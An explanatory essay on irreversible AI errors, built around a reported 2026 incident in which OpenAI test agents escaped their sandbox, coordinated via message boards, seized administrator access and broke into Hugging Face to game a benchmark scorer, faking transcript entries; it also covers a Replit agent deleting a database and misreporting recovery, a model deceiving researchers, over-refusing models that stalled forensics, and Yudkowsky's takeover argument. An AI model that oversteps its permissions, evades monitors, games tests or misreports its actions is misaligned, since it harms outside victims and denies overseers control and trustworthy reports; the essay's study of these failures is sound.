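# Irreversible errors from powerful AI systems, and whether the risk is concentrated just after AGI arrives

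## What makes an error irreversible, and which period is meant

An irreversible error is one whose main harm nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifices. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When a boiler bursts, for example, engineers find out why and give the next one a better valve. Some researchers argue that sufficiently capable AI systems could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to build the next version. Some of them also expect the danger to be greatest in the first years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do.

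The claim that powerful AI could cause irreversible errors is separate from the claim that the risk is concentrated just after AGI arrives. Someone might think that AI could ruin the human future but that the danger will stay roughly level for a century. Someone else might expect the early years to be the worst but think that people will be able to repair whatever goes wrong in them. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of "irreversible" and "after AGI".

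### Three grades of error

A builder who puts a partition wall in the wrong place has made a costly but reversible error. She can knock the wall down and rebuild it in the right place, though she loses a week and some plasterboard.

A survivable loss is one in which the harm is permanent but the person who made the mistake can still learn from it. For example, a man drops his phone into the sea with the only photographs of his late mother on it. He loses the pictures for good, but he lives on and backs up his next phone.

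A disabling error takes away the means of correcting errors, including itself. For example, an old man signs his house, his savings and a power of attorney over to a dishonest nephew. He would need money and legal standing to reverse this, and he has just given both away. A daughter or a court may still rescue him, but only because they are outside the arrangement and have kept their own powers. If humanity as a whole made the equivalent mistake, nobody would be left outside it to reverse it.

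Survivable losses and disabling errors are both irreversible in the sense defined above. Whether an error is survivable or disabling also depends on whose point of view one takes. A plane crash is a disabling error for the passengers but a survivable loss for aviation, because investigators are still alive to learn from it. Trial and error works as long as someone survives the error with enough power to act on what they learned.

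At the scale of humanity, a disabling error is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three such endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is the least obvious of these because people could in principle be alive and even prosperous under it. They count it as existential only if humanity has lost its influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it. A related term is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Losing control of one system for an afternoon may do only harm that can be repaired.

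A death toll is therefore a poor guide to irreversibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, citing the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as examples. Societies recovered from both, though they were among the worst disasters in recorded history. A quiet transfer of authority to machines might kill nobody and still be impossible to reverse. The difference between severity and permanence also makes the pessimist's case harder to prove. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not yet evidence that it could cause a permanent endpoint, and each step from the first failure to the loss of all recovery options needs its own argument.

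### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gives an early and unusually exact version of the worry. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He started from checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could clearly beat the people who had written them. If a machine can surprise its maker, the maker has to watch it and correct it as it runs, and Wiener thought people might be too slow for this. They may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver may react to a wall only after the car has hit it.

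Wiener pointed out that an off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. He compared lacking that knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient falls over. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want.

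On this view, whether an error is reversible depends partly on how soon people notice it. The same mistake by the same machine may be easy to fix if someone notices on the first day and disastrous if nobody notices for six months. One hopeful reply to Wiener is that faster monitoring could move some errors into a milder grade without any change to the machine, though it would not help with actions that do their damage in one step.

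Wiener also described a case in which learning from experience is impossible. He thought it likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

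I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the idea that machines might take over their own improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

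Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The proviso matters a great deal, however, because people are to get their instructions for controlling the machine from the machine itself. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, so if the first were not docile, it or its descendants would design the replacements. It is hard to see who would repair such a failure, though Good did not write that it would be beyond repair.

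The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general statement in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). Endurable risks include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include death (personal) and genocide (local). Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal existential.

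He argues that trial and error has shaped the habits and institutions people use to handle epidemics, wars, earthquakes and industrial accidents, all of which have happened many times. People see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. With an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before the first instance. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question and who might otherwise have withdrawn it.

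Bostrom holds that a risk exists whenever people have reason, given what they know, to assign some probability to a bad outcome, even if that outcome later turns out to have been physically impossible. A society that follows his advice on prevention will therefore sometimes give up real benefits to avoid things that could never have happened.

Humanities scholars have objected to the definition itself. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, says Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that planet-wide mass suffering doesn't count if humanity survives it. Bostrom had partly anticipated this, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. The objection has some force against using the definition to decide which suffering deserves attention, but less here, because the issue is whether anyone remains who can learn from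 the error. The high bar seems about right for that purpose.

Bostrom's claim is also limited to existential disasters, which he says people cannot learn from afterward. Smaller failures by weaker systems still occur, and people can learn from them. How far those lessons apply to much more capable systems is one of the main points in dispute.

### Why "just after AGI" has no agreed starting date

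Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Chalmers uses the word in much the same way in *The Singularity*, and describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to that level in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. AGI is harder to define. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use a different threshold, and in September 2026 this disagreement became a public quarrel.

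On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He also said that an AGI era was beginning and that people could date it from "this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026), which leaves the starting date uncertain by two model releases. OpenAI did not make the AGI claim formally in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

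The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI system into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the aim. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

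That is a large advance. ARC Prize nevertheless said that it was not claiming AGI, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the outside world. Results on office work were less one-sided. Business Standard reported 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores do not settle whether Astra outperforms humans at most paid work, but they make it hard to call the answer obvious.

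The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, accepted that GPT-6 Astra was a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI and that nobody yet knew how robust the new abilities were. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Business Today reported that he thought Astra met one or two points of his ten-point definition of AGI. He also objected that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had declared AGI achieved without defining it. Earlier in the year Huang had offered a modest definition, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

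In Huang's view the years just after AGI have already begun, and in Brockman's they may have, but by Marcus's definition they haven't started. The three disagree partly about what Astra can do and partly about what "AGI" means.

Even a better definition may not yield a clean date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that "human-level" is a poor marker, because weak AI systems will have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong ones will be well outside the human range. Astra's scores fit MIRI's description of weak systems. If MIRI is also right about strong ones, there may never be a year in which AI is simply as good as people.

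### Two thresholds that can be dated separately

The arguments about danger mostly do not need AGI as such. They need one of two more specific abilities.

One threshold is the ability to automate AI research, which is what Good's argument requires. A system could design better AI systems while being very bad at negotiating a lease or running a hospital, and that could start an intelligence explosion. AI may well reach this threshold gradually, and people could see it approaching, at least roughly, by recording how much of the work of building new models still needs a human.

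The other is the ability to take over from humanity if the AI tried, which is known as a decisive strategic advantage. One system might have it, or a group of systems together. It depends on the world as well as on the AI, because a system that could overpower a careless and heavily automated society might get nowhere against a careful one. Sienicki and Sienicki express a related thought as a gap,

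G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can bring about at time t, and C_control(t) for the capacity of people and institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and not something anyone can calculate. It does make clear that a growing gap may still be safe if the margin was large to begin with, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. They add that control can fail even if AI does not surpass humans in every domain, for instance when more limited systems run at great scale or make consequential decisions.

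The takeover threshold is much harder to date than the research threshold, since the only direct test would be an attempt. Some writers call the point when AI systems first have this ability the "first critical try", because from then on safety depends on the systems not choosing to use it. Either threshold could come first, and the interval between them could be long or short. Ten years would give people time to study very capable systems whose errors they could still correct, but a few months would give them very little.

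Two questions therefore apply to each historical case and each AI incident. The first is whether anyone can undo the error and, if not, whether anyone remains who can learn from it and act. The second is when such an error is most likely. This depends on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate could peak soon after one of these thresholds, stay high for as long as the dangerous systems exist, or climb slowly for decades.

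## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026: what could be undone

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, running commands and using software. Nobody had asked these agents to attack anyone. The break-in is the clearest case so far of a serious error by current AI systems, partly because two long accounts of it came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after six days at OpenAI's offices. Its three authors worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

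### How a request for a file became a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a set of computers with no intended route to the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

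Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing the sandbox.

The first signs came on 12 May, when an agent missing a file during a training run left a note on a server that many agents installed software from. The note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had found a way onto the internet, and around the same time a team inside OpenAI saw part of this.

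On 26 June agents gained administrator powers over the shared server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run. The agents continued until their traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The following day responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

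That evening one agent started a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents joined it over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the web and shared them with the others. On Saturday 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data and then began running their own commands on the company's machines. Within 13 hours of gaining that foothold, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

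Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The attack had already slowed, because a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, had ended at about the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why the runs ended together.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI went public on 21 July. It had found out a week after Hugging Face did, and partly by luck. Nobody knows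 how long it would have taken if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own systems.

### Cheating on a test

The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' aim. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the codes honestly. They hoped that other people's test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would give them clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes on the first evening.

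In either version the agents were cheating on a test, and neither investigation found a larger plan. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the transcripts, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. That makes it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have considered what they did cheating.

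### What people could stop, restore or revoke

OpenAI and Hugging Face could reverse most of the damage. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, but four days later it had to shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the routes used for the break-in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face could do this because it was outside OpenAI's systems and had kept enough control of its own to lock the agents out.

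Some repairs did not last. Rebuilding the server on 6 July kept the agents off the internet for only two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator powers. Revoking a credential works only if the people doing it know about every copy and every way to make a new one.

Several worse harms did not happen. Agents changed code in a private Hugging Face repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed before the change reached any product. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted piece of software with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and verified that its published software was clean. If a corrupted package had reached Hugging Face's users, the repair would have depended on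 each of them hearing about it and acting.

### What nobody could take back

The permanent losses were mostly of private information. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and several sets of private test data, including one file of 731 megabytes. A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot make copied source code useless to the outsider who has it. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but the agents also put portions of the private data in public places on Hugging Face, encrypted in at least one case, and it would be hard to prove that nobody else copied them.

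The leak of customer data seems to have been small. According to a statement reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were taking, and some technical records of search queries. The test is probably less useful now, since a private benchmark loses value once its contents leak. Other people also now know that this kind of attack works, and OpenAI expects criminals to copy it.

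The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence, which could make it harder for people to learn from such an error. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they saw were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts unless the two groups mean different records. If agents had been able to rewrite the whole record, people might have repaired the damage without finding out what caused it.

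On the grades set out earlier, most of the harm was costly but reversible, and some was a survivable loss. None of it came close to disabling either company, let alone everyone else.

### A health portal, a software package and a deleted database

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*, an Albanian news report, lists Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, among several public bodies whose systems the agent entered. According to Mesazhi, OpenAI apologised, accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner and promised to pay for security work. A late report does harm of its own,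 because the victim, had it known, might have used those 84 days to change passwords or warn patients.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Withdrawing such a package stops new downloads, but somebody still has to find and clean each machine that has already run it, which is manageable for 15 machines.

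An older and simpler case involves Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. An AI system's statement about whether its mistake can be reversed is therefore poor evidence. People should check it whether the answer is yes or no, since a system could also report that a permanent loss is nothing to worry about.

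### Hours to do the harm, days to notice it

The table compares the delays. Its last column gives the time until somebody acted or passed on the news, which can be much longer than the time until somebody first saw a sign of the problem.

| What the agents did | Start | What people did, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over OpenAI's shared server | 26 June | OpenAI took it offline, 5 July | 9 days |
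| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face cut them off, 13 July | 2 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Accessed the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |

The agents went from one compromised program to broad control at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Even a fast human response can be too slow at this pace. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. They also solved the task OpenAI had set them, three minutes before the shutdown began.

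In June OpenAI had the off switch that Wiener wrote about and a working alarm. Its staff correctly traced the alarm to agents misusing a server, but decided to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Better sensors would not have fixed this part of the problem, because the responders already had the facts and misjudged what they meant.

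OpenAI has since widened its use of monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. In the most severe cases, the staff it alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because these agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The rule about pausing seems the more important change, because on 27 June it would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to carry on.

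Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, which helped it catch the intrusion sooner, and then to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The refusals delayed the repair, and Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

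Slow attribution is also dangerous because a government could retaliate against the wrong country, and changing passwords would not undo that. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI acknowledged its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Until then, nobody had publicly named a culprit, and Hugging Face had already gone to the police. Its chief executive later said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Schneier says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

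### The pauses and the shelved model

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired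 the weaknesses they had used. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they had found at OpenAI on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

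Between the start of the September pause and the announcement of its end, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems work at OpenAI, said that it fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions, and that there were also problems with how it told users what it had done. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). The research model behind the July attack had been trained to persist in much the same way. Developers will remain under pressure to train for persistence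 because it makes agents useful.

Withholding a model is one of the least disruptive corrections, because no customer depends on it yet. It is also easy to reverse. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, so the decision stops one version without ruling out later ones built on the same base.

### Did people learn fast enough?

All this can reassure someone who trusts trial and error. The permanent losses were small, and both companies survived to repair their systems. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts and publish most of what they found. This was an early step towards the independent investigation that aviation relies on, although OpenAI set the scope and excluded its own handling of the incident. The company also held back a model it had been about to sell. OpenAI may also be reacting faster. It dated the September escape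 to 20 September, and an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun the same day, so it seems to have responded within about a day.

OpenAI adds that the July tests were unlike normal use. It later reran such tests with the instructions and software it gives to customers, and its preliminary experiments found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers will keep running their newest and least understood models with reduced safeguards, because that is how they find out what the models can do.

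The pessimist can point to missed chances. Before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules on or around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They took firm action only the third time, and the agents were back on the internet three days later. The September escape came after weeks of security work. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the two famous cases were only two of many.

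The agents' own aims also largely limited the harm. They held administrator powers inside two companies and used them to look for ways to pass a test. Their runs then ended, for reasons nobody has explained, before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. Equally capable agents that wanted to keep their access would have been harder to remove. The agents were also weak compared with the systems that worry people most. They posted their plans where investigators could later read them, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

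The pessimist's case is more convincing for July, when correction came too slowly even though the systems were hardly trying to avoid it. The months since are harder to judge, and how far lessons from these agents apply to much more capable ones is a separate dispute. A response within a day would still have been too slow at Hugging Face, where the agents needed less than 13 hours. OpenAI now allows itself an hour between a worrying flag and a pause, which would have been fast enough if the monitors had noticed the problem and the on-call staff had followed the rule.

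## Lost Mars probes and the argument that superintelligence allows one attempt

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have taken over the world, so people survived the mistake and could study it. AI safety researchers disagree about how much studying such mistakes will help with systems that could take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is the best-known pessimist in this dispute. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", when AI systems first become able to take over. Alignment means giving an AI system aims its makers would approve of.

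Yudkowsky accepted that people could gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand. To show what they would be missing, he imagined people who could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything. With unlimited retries, he thought, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, returned to the argument with two lost spacecraft and a lost war. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

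### Two spacecraft that nobody could go and fix

NASA launched the Viking 1 lander in August 1975, and it worked on the surface of Mars for six years before its battery began to deteriorate seriously. Nobody could fly out to replace the battery, but the engineers had expected something to go wrong eventually, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. As Yudkowsky tells it, on 11 November 1982 they sent an update meant to keep the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that the lander could receive no more updates, including one to undo the damage. Engineers estimated where the antenna might be pointing and tried to make contact, but never succeeded.

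This was a disabling error for the lander because it destroyed the means of correcting the error. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which keep it up without making it weightless, so it falls if they stop working. The link likewise let engineers on Earth correct the lander, but the lander was still too far away to reach, so once the link broke they were as helpless as if they had never built one.

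The comparison is useful when a company promises to correct its AI systems after release. The company would rely on monitoring tools, passwords and off switches, any of which a fault could disable. A capable AI system might also disable them on purpose, whereas the Viking update did its damage by accident. OpenAI's agents took a small step in this direction in July, when they gave themselves administrator accounts.

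The radio link was still worth having, because without it nobody could have tried to save the battery, and Yudkowsky does not suggest otherwise. Designers can also provide several independent means of correction so that one mistake does not disable them all. This works only if the means are independent in practice, which is hard to check without breaking one of them.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted.

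Engineers can shake a spacecraft, spin it in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Yudkowsky stresses that conditions were otherwise favourable, because NASA had flown earlier probes, the relevant physics was essentially complete, and the parts were simple compared with a large computer program. He grants that this knowledge helped and that the mission would have failed much earlier without it, but he argues that people "had not learned enough" from earlier, slightly different spacecraft to get this one to Mars.

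Two failures are too few to give a failure rate, and Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. A former aerospace engineer who commented on his essay gave rough figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities and start-ups often build from standard parts. Roughly half of those launched up to about 2009 never made contact or fell silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. The engineer attributed most of the improvement to companies launching many copies of one design and to universities buying parts that had already flown. This supports Yudkowsky's view that retries matter a great deal. However, about half of the early cubesats survived their first days, although cubesats are among the easiest spacecraft to build.

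Both Mars probes were lost, but no one died, and NASA went on to build others. The cases illustrate how a project can run out of chances, but they are not precedents for an error that humanity cannot survive.

### From a lost spacecraft to a lost civilisation

Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France to show why speed matters. French planners in the 1930s expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would have given France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French could respond, and France fell. The French had fought Germany before, and the invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but they still didn't have time to rebuild their defences. France recovered its independence only because it had undefeated allies, which humanity would not have if AI systems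 defeated it as a whole.

He also uses the example of a shoe company to answer the objection that AI development consists of many small attempts. The founder can throw away a bad shoe design and try another, but she usually gets only one chance at the company, because the money runs out. Many of the steps in a project may allow for mistakes even though the whole project does not.

His argument can be put in three premises:

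1. Any AI system that people can safely allow to fail is one that could not take over if it tried.
2. A system that could take over will differ from those earlier systems, or be in a different situation, in ways that affect whether it is safe.
3. If such a system turns against people and wins, nobody gets another attempt.

People must therefore rely on safety methods that they have never been able to test under the conditions that matter most. The fact that nobody can repair a failure does not show that failure is likely. That conclusion also requires the claim that people will not have learned enough from weaker systems, and most of the dispute is about this claim.

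The premise that safe tests involve only systems that could not take over is nearly true by definition. But whether a system can take over depends on its situation as well as its abilities. Developers could in principle study a very capable system in a well-guarded laboratory where it could not take over, then release the same system, changing only its surroundings. The laboratory would have to contain the system, however, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped from one within two days of its repair.

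Yudkowsky uses an example about trust to argue that the dangerous case is different. Repaying a ten-dollar loan is a poor test of whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars. His character may not have changed between the two loans, but he can see that only the larger sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that can reason about its prospects might behave well as long as it expects misbehavior to fail.

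This makes testing an AI different from testing a spacecraft, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explained in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. A rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is being tested, so engineers can learn from a test with a dummy of the right weight in the astronaut's seat. Kokotajlo imagines flight software with a hidden variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 when real astronauts are aboard. If other parts of the software depended on that variable and nobody could read the code, a perfect test record would be weak evidence that the software would work with astronauts aboard.

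The example about money also suggests a reply, because people who entrust others with billions do not rely only on character. They also use auditors, second signatures and courts to make it likely that a thief is caught and the money recovered, so that even the theft of a billion dollars would not be a critical failure. Whether people could do the same with AI depends on whether the auditors would be strong enough, and many of them would probably be AI systems too.

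Yudkowsky is also pessimistic for a more general reason. He thinks people understand what happens inside current AI systems far less well than NASA understood the conditions in space, and that good engineers succeed partly because they turn down projects they do not understand. In his example, an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely stopped ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what a working virus would be like. He thinks the same caution would rule out building superintelligence with anything like present methods. This is a claim about how poor present knowledge is, so someone could accept all three premises and still think that the knowledge will improve in time.

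### Whether "one attempt" adds anything to "extinction"

One commenter asked whether there was any extinction threat that people would get more than one attempt to solve. He gave the example of a giant asteroid on course for Earth. Extinction is always permanent, so if "one shot" means only that, the phrase does not distinguish AI from other extinction threats.

Another commenter replied that an attempt is critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid is better thought of as a deadline, because if there is time, people can send a mission to deflect it, see what went wrong and send another. A hostile superintelligence, once launched, could stop anyone from launching a second one. This distinction seems real, and it means that people can use extra time to make more attempts at deflecting an asteroid, but only to prepare for the one attempt at superintelligence.

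Whether an attempt counts as the "first" is a matter of degree. As Kokotajlo points out, the first rocket to reach orbit meets conditions that no earlier rocket has met. An eleventh space capsule built exactly like ten successful ones is hardly a first attempt, even if its crew is new. The one-attempt argument therefore depends on how closely earlier attempts resemble the dangerous one.

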